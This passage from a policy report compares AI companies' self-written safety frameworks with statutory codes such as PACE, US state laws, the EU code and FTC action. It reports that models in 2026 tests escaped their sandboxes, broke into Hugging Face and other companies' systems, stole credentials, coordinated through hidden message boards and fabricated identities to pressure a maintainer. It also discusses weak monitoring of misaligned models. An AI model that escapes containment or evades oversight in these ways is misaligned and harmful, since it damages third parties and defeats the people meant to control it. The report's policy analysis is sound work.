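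Anthropic's policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For automated research, Anthropic recommends controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting round the rules on using its models. Its own plan is less demanding. Anthropic promises to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour, but it makes no guarantee about how safe models capable of automated research would be.

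None of the three frameworks gives an outside body the power to stop a release. Anthropic's comes closest to requiring a second opinion. If the company wants to go ahead with a risky model partly because rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide, and tell the board and the trust afterwards.

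### How the promises have changed

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, contained the strongest promise. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains that the company committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. A rewrite in October 2024 kept that commitment.

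The version of 24 February 2026 made the promise conditional. Anthropic now promises to delay a model that crosses the automated-research threshold if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon build such a model, or strong evidence that all the competitors who can build one have contained the risk. In the first case, it can stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. Anthropic said it made the change because if one developer paused while careless rivals carried on, those rivals would set the pace and the world could end up less safe.

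This is a serious argument, but it leaves the promise weakest when rivals are careless, which is when the public might most want a company to keep it. Anthropic also acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. An update in April clarified that the company remained free to pause in other circumstances, but that is much weaker than a promise to do so.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI had already reserved the right to lower its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that the risks have really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the change will not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Google DeepMind had written two months earlier that its adoption of some measures might depend on whether other companies adopted them too.

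Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the same update removed mass manipulation from the dangers the framework covers. OpenAI planned to deal with it through usage rules and investigations of misuse instead. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the rewrite focused more sharply on the risks that matter most and strengthened the requirements for reducing them. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic's review, found the new text clearly better organised. But the reviewer thought it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that a safeguard worked.

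In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed a security promise shortly before it had to keep it. Its stricter protections were supposed to stop most attackers from stealing a model, including insiders other than highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May it excluded all sophisticated insiders, and later that month it released Claude Opus 4 under these protections. Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from many people using an unguarded model, and that the few employees capable of theft added little to that danger. That may well be right, but an outsider cannot easily tell whether the company changed its analysis or could not meet the original standard in time.

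Other changes have gone the opposite way. Since February 2026 Anthropic has had to publish regular risk reports, which it presented as part of an effort to make its decisions more transparent and accountable (Anthropic, 2026). In April it gave the trust the power to demand an outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. The changelog describes this change without giving a reason.

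Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between late February and early July 2026. To change the policy, the company needs only its board's approval, after consultation with the trust, and it can publish a new version on the day that version takes effect. Revising a PACE code usually requires outside consultation and always requires an order laid before Parliament.

### Grading the promises

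In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies. They used 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions. The researchers scored each company on each criterion, with supporting quotations.

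Anthropic came top with 34%, Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Many of the gaps therefore existed despite workable examples at other companies. The widest gap was in governance, where copying the best practices would have earned 75% but the median was 20%. Seven companies scored nothing for internal audit.

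The wording was often loose. Companies wrote that they "may consider" pausing, or would act "as appropriate", without making clear who would make the final decision. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers they had not already thought of. Some commitments had become weaker without a clear explanation.

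The percentages are less reliable than these findings. Some of the graders had helped write the model framework behind the criteria, so a low score partly measures how far a policy departs from their own proposal. The graders also acknowledge that scoring involves judgment and that a company's written commitments may not match what it does. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, so its 34% score does not apply to the current version.

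### Checking whether companies kept them

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the conduct of 16 companies that had signed eight commitments to the American government in 2023 and 2024. These included testing models before release, securing them against theft and reporting their limitations. The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and searched for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

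The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple, which had signed only in July 2024, scored lowest, at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model. The average score for protecting them was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, which does not prove that a company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. Some of the companies with zeros mostly did not develop models, so the commitment hardly suited them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that nobody arranged to check the commitments than that the companies ignored them.

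Anthropic has listed its own lapses on a web page that records changes to its policy (Anthropic, 2026). In October 2024, it reviewed its first year under the policy and found that it had completed one round of tests three days late. It had also changed a test without updating the policy, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and not designed some tests to provide the safety margin it had promised. It judged that all of these lapses posed minimal risk.

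The company responded mainly by relaxing the policy. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin, arguing that rushed tests were worse and that nobody could yet calculate such a margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, and a company that wanted to hide its failings would not have published the list. But the company itself wrote the rules, found the breaches, judged them harmless and loosened the rules it had broken.

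### METR's review of Anthropic

Anthropic has also let METR, an outside non-profit that evaluates frontier models, review the reasoning in parts of two of its risk reports. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report's section on the danger of AI automating research did not adequately support its conclusion.

Anthropic published the next report, its *Risk Report* (2026), in August. One section assesses the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which have goals their developers did not intend. Anthropic argued that its models probably lacked strong hidden abilities, that severe undetected misalignment was unlikely, and that its safeguards would probably stop much of the harm. The section includes a review by Claude, the company's own model. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had rated this risk "very low"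 in February but raised it to "low" after security incidents involving its models.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. It put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and on Anthropic's training of models to behave well. METR's agreement with Anthropic is therefore temporary, since each more capable model weakens the main reason for it.

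METR also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence implied.

The review was also limited, because Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions in response to the company's comments.

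Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic then gave METR researchers access to its internal systems similar to an employee's. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on much more private data. METR could publish its broad conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work.

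On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July had been low. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic had concluded, less confidently than before, that they had not.

The disagreement matters because that conclusion can determine how much scrutiny the company has to accept. Under its policy, Anthropic must get an outside review of a heavily redacted report only if it concludes that a model has crossed the threshold for automated research, or if the trust asks for one. Anthropic had also revised that threshold on 8 July, a week before the date the August report covers. The new text makes clear that AI could speed up research dramatically without meeting the threshold if other factors slowed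 progress enough to keep the overall pace steady. Anthropic said that it wanted to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that this had "proven difficult to operationalize".

### Should companies write their own rules?

Companies know their models better than outsiders do, and they can correct a bad rule quickly. In 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its tests in advance because its most accurate ones were changing too often for the board to approve each one. Wang and colleagues point out that voluntary rules also let companies try different ways of meeting a commitment and follow one approach across countries with different laws. Lawmakers can then adopt what works, and GovAI notes that the frameworks have already been a basis for legislation in America and Europe.

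Another argument for patience is that nobody yet knows how to write a good technical standard. The AI safety researcher Ajeya Cotra points out that there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a test may show only that training taught the model to pass it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she worries that talk of auditing companies is premature, because they do not make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute.

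That uncertainty is a reason to publish more evidence, as Cotra's title suggests, but it does not make the companies better judges of their own safety. If the science is too weak for an auditor to reach a firm verdict, it is also too weak for a company, which has money at stake. Stelling and colleagues add that a company that never states how much risk it will accept ends up defining acceptable risk as whatever remains after the safeguards it happens to choose.

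Anthropic largely agrees that self-assessment is not enough. In its policy, it acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are adequate.

The expertise argument therefore supports giving companies a large part in designing tests and drafting technical rules. It is a much weaker reason to let them decide how much risk other people should bear, or whether they have kept their own promises. Detectives also knew more about interviewing than judges did, but they were bad at predicting when a suspect's request for a solicitor would hinder an investigation.

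### How far the old faults apply

Vague wording is the fault that the frameworks most clearly share with the Judges' Rules. Whether a company has kept a promise to make a "strong argument" that a model is safe depends on who judges the argument, much as the meaning of "unreasonable delay or hindrance" depended on the police officer. Anthropic could identify its three-day delay because its first policy set a deadline, but it has since dropped some of the exact requirements it failed to meet. A few definitions have become more precise, including the one for automated research, though Anthropic has had to revise that one repeatedly.

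AI companies' safety frameworks are much less obscure than police force orders were, because the main ones are public and Anthropic logs changes to its own. But the public often cannot see the evidence that a company has followed its framework.

Missing records are less of a problem than in the Confait case, because AI companies can log much of what their models do. Anthropic's August report has a long appendix on how it monitors its models. But outsiders see only what the company releases. METR saw more than the public did, and still could not publish most of its best evidence in November.

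The frameworks themselves also largely lack a dependable sanction. Anthropic's staff can report suspected breaches, including anonymously, and the board gets quarterly updates on them. The company has also promised to commission an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether it followed its main procedures, not whether its judgments about risk were sound. The policy sets no penalty for failing the review. The company could lose customers, staff or public trust after a bad result, but any further consequence would have to come from outside the policy.

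## Which laws already make AI safety frameworks binding?

A company that breaks its safety framework can now face consequences under several laws. California, New York and Illinois bind a company to the framework it writes. The European Union sets its own duties and accepts a code of practice drafted by outside experts as one way to meet them. American consumer law, which is much older, lets a federal agency act against a company that misleads its customers about safety.

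### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in California on 29 September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Its main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained or started training such a model and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

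Computing power is easy to measure in advance but is only a rough guide to danger. A company that builds equally capable models with less computing power could fall outside the Act. From January 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, though only the legislature can change them.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, its protection of model weights, and the risks from using its models internally. The Act does not set a threshold or require a particular safeguard, so a company could probably satisfy this part by describing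 a rather weak approach to all ten.

The Act covers only catastrophic risks, meaning risks that a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaping its developer's or user's control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight.

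When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any part outside evaluators played. It also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An AI agent that broke into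 another company's computers without hurting anyone might therefore fall outside the reporting duty.

The whistleblower rules protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of such incidents. A company may not punish them for telling the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague that the company has broken the Act or is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee sues and shows that speaking up contributed to their punishment, the company must prove, to a high standard, that it would have punished them anyway. Other staff must rely on California's general whistleblower law.

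Only the Attorney General can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. A large frontier developer is liable if it fails to publish a required document, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, fails to report an incident, or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The last of these makes the company's own promises legally binding. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty clause doesn't cover them.

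### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, and the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes. She signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced much of the text with California's wording but kept several of New York's own provisions, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It also aligned the Act's coverage with California's. The original Act had a second test that covered only models costing more than $100 million in computing to train.

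New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Published accounts of the start date conflict because the original Act was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law. The amending text, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, changed the date to 1 January 2027, and the state's online copy of the statute, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), gives the same date.

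Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The act uses the same coverage thresholds and the same ten subjects. It takes effect in two stages, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties a year later |
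| Time to report an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |
| Whistleblower rules | Yes, and employees can sue | None in the Act | Yes, but no new right to sue |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
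| Who can seek it | Attorney General | Attorney General | Attorney General |

All three states still require a report within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. In New York and Illinois, the 72 hours start once a developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has happened, so the developer can't wait to finish its own investigation before reporting.

New York and Illinois also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts. Although the requirement resembles a licence, the regulator does not have to decide whether a model is safe. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

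New York's new office can make rules to implement the Act, and it can consider requiring companies to report or publish more. Of the three states, New York comes closest to the arrangement under PACE, in which a minister sets detailed rules under a statute. But the Act describes the office's power in terms of the information companies provide. The office could probably demand a fuller account of a company's tests, but it is much less clear that it could set the level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

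The main addition in Illinois is the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes it as a move from documenting how a company manages risk to showing that its processes work as intended. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier AI safety and to unredacted versions of what the company has published. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish it with appropriate redactions and send a copy to the state.

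This gives an auditor a firmer position than METR had when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, since Anthropic could have vetoed publication. But the company still chooses and pays the auditor, who may hope to be hired again the following year. The Attorney General is entitled to see the report only with the redactions the company is allowed to make. The auditor also decides whether the company has "substantially complied" with the Act, which mostly means whether it has done what it promised in its own framework, so a company with a lax framework could pass easily.

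The three laws could still set the pattern for the country. State lawmakers estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market (Dougherty, Capitol News Illinois, 2026). Because the laws require nearly identical contents, a company is unlikely to write a separate framework for each state.

### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers regardless of what they have promised. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, protect it against theft, and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

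The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting, and more than 1,000 participants, including the companies that would have to follow the code, commented. The experts finished in July 2025, and the Commission and a board of member states judged the code adequate. The experts had a strong reason to finish, because the Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules itself if no adequate code was ready by August.

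The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta refused to sign. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, complained of legal uncertainties and of measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*.

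Signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it is meeting its duties. A company that does not sign has the same duties and must persuade the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Commission must also take into account commitments made under the code when it sets a fine. Signing does not protect a company from enforcement, but it should make the AI Office's requests easier to predict.

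The code's safety chapter commits each signatory to write its own framework and share it with the AI Office. The company still sets its own levels of acceptable risk, but it has to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had removed mass manipulation from its framework in April 2025, but by signing the code a few months later it agreed to assess manipulation, at least for models it offers in Europe.

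The Commission could give the code more weight by using its power under the Act to approve it and give it "general validity" across the EU, through a procedure in which a committee of member states votes. It is not obvious how much this would change for a company like Meta, because the Act would still let a developer comply by other adequate means. The Commission would probably then judge those means against the code, without requiring developers to follow every line of it. The code was still voluntary when enforcement began, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

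The EU AI Act's penalties are much larger than those in the American states. The law firm Wilson Sonsini's briefing *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with €10 billion in turnover could therefore be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can also demand information, examine a model, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall the model. Under SB 53, by contrast, California's Attorney General can only go to court for a penalty after a violation.

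### What the Commission has done since August 2026

The Commission's powers over these companies took effect on 2 August 2026. It had already spent a year in what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* describes these dialogues as the AI Office's "first tool of choice". The office uses formal powers when dialogue is not enough. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), the office also opened confidential channels for whistleblowers and complaints. It can draw on a panel of 60 independent experts.

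It faced a difficult case almost at once. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models had left a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

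On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers of general-purpose models in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that he had found the office very cooperative until then. He took the requests as a sign that it now expected companies to have their documents ready.

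The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could recall a model. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly over specific incidents. The Commission would not comment on which model versions were available in the EU. That could matter because the Act's duties apply to models that companies place on the European market, and an agent that causes trouble during testing may be running on a model that nobody outside the company can use.

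In October the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) called this the first test of the rules. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed how far the Act reached. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wrote again in November to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. The Commission also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

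On 6 December the EU was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported that formal investigations could open before the end of the month. After four months of enforcement, the EU had sent several rounds of questions but had not opened a formal investigation of either company. That is not especially slow for a regulator using new powers under an untested statute to deal with a novel kind of incident.

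Checking the answers is a harder problem for the Commission. Uuk's newsletter summarises an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers. The signatories pointed out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. The Commission has the legal power to examine a model directly, so its ability to check these claims depends partly on staff and skills.

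### Existing consumer law in the United States

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer law, can act against "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

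The FTC has long used its power over deceptive practices against companies that broke their own privacy policies, and it could do the same with safety frameworks. If a company told customers that it tested every model for a certain danger and then skipped the tests, the FTC would not need an AI law to argue that the company had deceived them.

In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer law, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). The investigation had begun that summer. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency then demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies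 had received similar demands. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and force changes to the design of its models. None of this is a finding that either company broke the law.

General law already applies to any public statement, whatever the company calls the document, but it fits catastrophic risk poorly. Consumer law protects customers, and many of the people a catastrophe would hurt may never have used the product or read anything about its safety. The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act. It normally obtains an order telling the company to stop, and fines follow if the company breaks that order.

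### The laws beside a PACE code

| | Who writes the text | Who approves it | What a breach costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACE code | The Home Secretary, after consultation in most cases | Both Houses of Parliament for a new code; the minister can revise one without a vote | No penalty for the breach alone; a court may exclude the evidence |
| California's SB 53 | The company | Nobody outside the company | Up to $1 million per violation |
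| New York's RAISE Act | The company | Nobody outside the company | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois's SB 315 | The company | Nobody, though an auditor checks compliance | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU code of practice | Independent experts; each signatory then writes its own framework | The Commission and member states judged the code adequate | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, if the company has breached the Act |
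| FTC's consumer law | The company, in its public statements | Nobody | Usually an order, then fines for breaking it |

The American state laws are almost the reverse of a PACE code. In England, the government writes the police codes, but breaching them carries no direct penalty. California directly penalizes AI developers for breaching safety frameworks that they wrote themselves and that the state cannot veto.

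### The incentive to promise less

Penalizing companies for violating their own safety frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Under SB 53, a lapse like Anthropic's three-day delay in testing would probably count as a failure to comply with its framework, although such a small breach might bring little or no penalty. A company that had promised to test "as appropriate" could have waited for months without clearly breaking the law.

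Companies can also keep ambitious promises out of their legally enforceable framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. This separation lets a company change or abandon its more demanding promises with less legal risk, even when those are the ones the public knows best. It may still be sensible, since a legal text and a statement of ambitions serve different purposes.

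SB 53 places some limits on how a company can rewrite its framework. If the company makes a material change, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. It must review the framework at least once a year, and it cannot drop any of the ten required subjects. It also may not make materially false or misleading statements in any document about how it manages catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. New York and Illinois have the same rules.

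These limits deal mainly with secrecy. No one has to approve the company's justification, so it could comply by explaining that its old promise had become expensive. The 30-day deadline for publishing runs from the change, so customers and officials may learn of a weaker rule after the company has started using it. Publication is still useful because it gives journalists, researchers and the company's own staff something to object to, but Anthropic already published its changes, with reasons for most of them, before any law required it to.

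There is little evidence so far that the laws have made companies promise less. Anthropic made its commitment to pause conditional the month after SB 53 took effect, but it gave competition as its reason, and Google DeepMind and OpenAI had hedged their promises in the same way before SB 53 became law. Avoiding a $1 million penalty is unlikely to be companies' main motive for softening their promises.

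The laws also require some developers to do more. Before SB 53, a large developer could withdraw its framework or never publish one. Now it must have one, and one that had said nothing about the risks of its internal models must describe how it handles them. The laws will probably raise the minimum standard but give developers less reason to go far above it.

Illinois's audit will probably give companies stronger reasons both to write precise frameworks and to keep them vague. An auditor needs claims it can check, so vague wording could lead to awkward findings about a company's internal controls. But each precise commitment adds something the auditor could find the company has breached. New York's office could counter the incentive to be vague by using its power over reporting to ask for specific facts, such as which tests a company ran and when, whatever the framework promised.

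The police codes largely avoid the problem because officers cannot change the rules that bind them. A detective who dislikes the rule requiring eight hours' rest can lobby the Home Office through his professional body, but he cannot shorten the rest period himself. The EU's approach comes closer to this than the American laws do. A company that weakens its framework in the EU still has a statutory duty to reduce systemic risk, and the Commission can decide that the new text does not meet that duty.

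## Could the AI incidents of 2026 trigger statutory codes?

Between April and July 2026, AI models broke into outside organisations' computers, or tried to, while OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute were testing them. Testers measure a model's hacking ability with exercises in an environment that they mean to seal off from the internet. They often test the model without the safeguards that customers' versions have, to see everything it can do. If the seal fails, an unusually dangerous version of the model can reach real computers.

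### What the models did

OpenAI's incident mainly involved a research model that the company never meant to release. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that copies of the model got onto the internet, left messages for one another on an internal system and searched other companies' computers for the answers to their exercises. They ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, and took login details and a limited amount of private data. Many of the copies already had the answers but kept going because they wrongly concluded that the scoring also checked how they had found the answers, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

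Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. It later admitted that one of its teams had noticed an agent using the improvised message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July had not understood what was going on. OpenAI monitored much of its other work for this kind of behaviour, but not these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

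The announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. The earliest incident happened in April. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that provided the test environment.

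In the worst of these incidents, a model took login details and got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published harmful code that ran on 15 real systems, and the model used stolen credentials to go further into a security company's network. The oldest of the three models carried on after recognising that its target was real, while the newest stopped. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

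The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models for the government, had a similar failure from 25 to 28 July, within days of OpenAI's announcement. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer, according to a statement quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. The attempts failed, and the institute knew of no real-world harm, according to extracts from its technical paper that the software developer Willison (2026) published on 5 August.

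More cases emerged in September. Fortune reported on the 26th that OpenAI's agents had again escaped from a secure test environment and that the company was pausing training for a second time. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) mentions reports that American companies' agents carried out cyberattacks on government bodies in Australia, the United States and Canada.

In the incidents that the companies and the institute have described themselves, the known harm is stolen credentials, exposed data and compromised systems. They mention no physical injuries in their accounts.

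### How governments responded

Members of the US House of Representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill to regulate frontier AI, on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The timing was probably a coincidence, because two of the bill's sponsors, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, had already produced a draft AI bill by early June, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

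The White House preferred a pledge, and in September it agreed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities with the leading developers. A White House task force has since given them until 31 December to set up internal safety teams and partnerships with outside evaluators, and until 31 January 2027 to set up internal controls and independent compliance committees, according to LaCasse in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*. It is unclear whether companies that miss these deadlines will face consequences. Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission and the European Commission were questioning companies under existing law.

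British ministers were more willing to talk about the danger than to propose legislation. In September the government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for dangerous AI. It argued that blocking a model in Britain would achieve little if people could still use or develop it elsewhere, according to a BBC report quoted in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). At the Labour Party conference that month, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill".

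The government's position shifted a little on 12 October. In *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced that ministers would explore strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect essential services from AI systems that escape human control, and consider how organisations could report serious AI incidents and near misses. Narayan now promised to "legislate wherever necessary". But because the aim is to protect services such as hospitals and utilities, any new duties may fall mainly on the organisations that run them rather than on AI developers.

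In November a Commons committee cited the recent incidents and listed ten gaps in the British rules. On the 30th the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told senior MPs that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He also confirmed that the Department for Work and Pensions had suffered a cyberattack that probably used AI tools. *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that Burnham set out four principles, including independent verification, but did not commit to a new law. Six days later Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, publicly opposed a new law.

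### How the incidents compare with the Confait case

The Confait case led to PACE only after a court had cleared three named teenagers, a judge had investigated, researchers had studied ordinary police questioning, and ministers had found a package that also gave the police something. The AI incidents have some of these features in weaker form.

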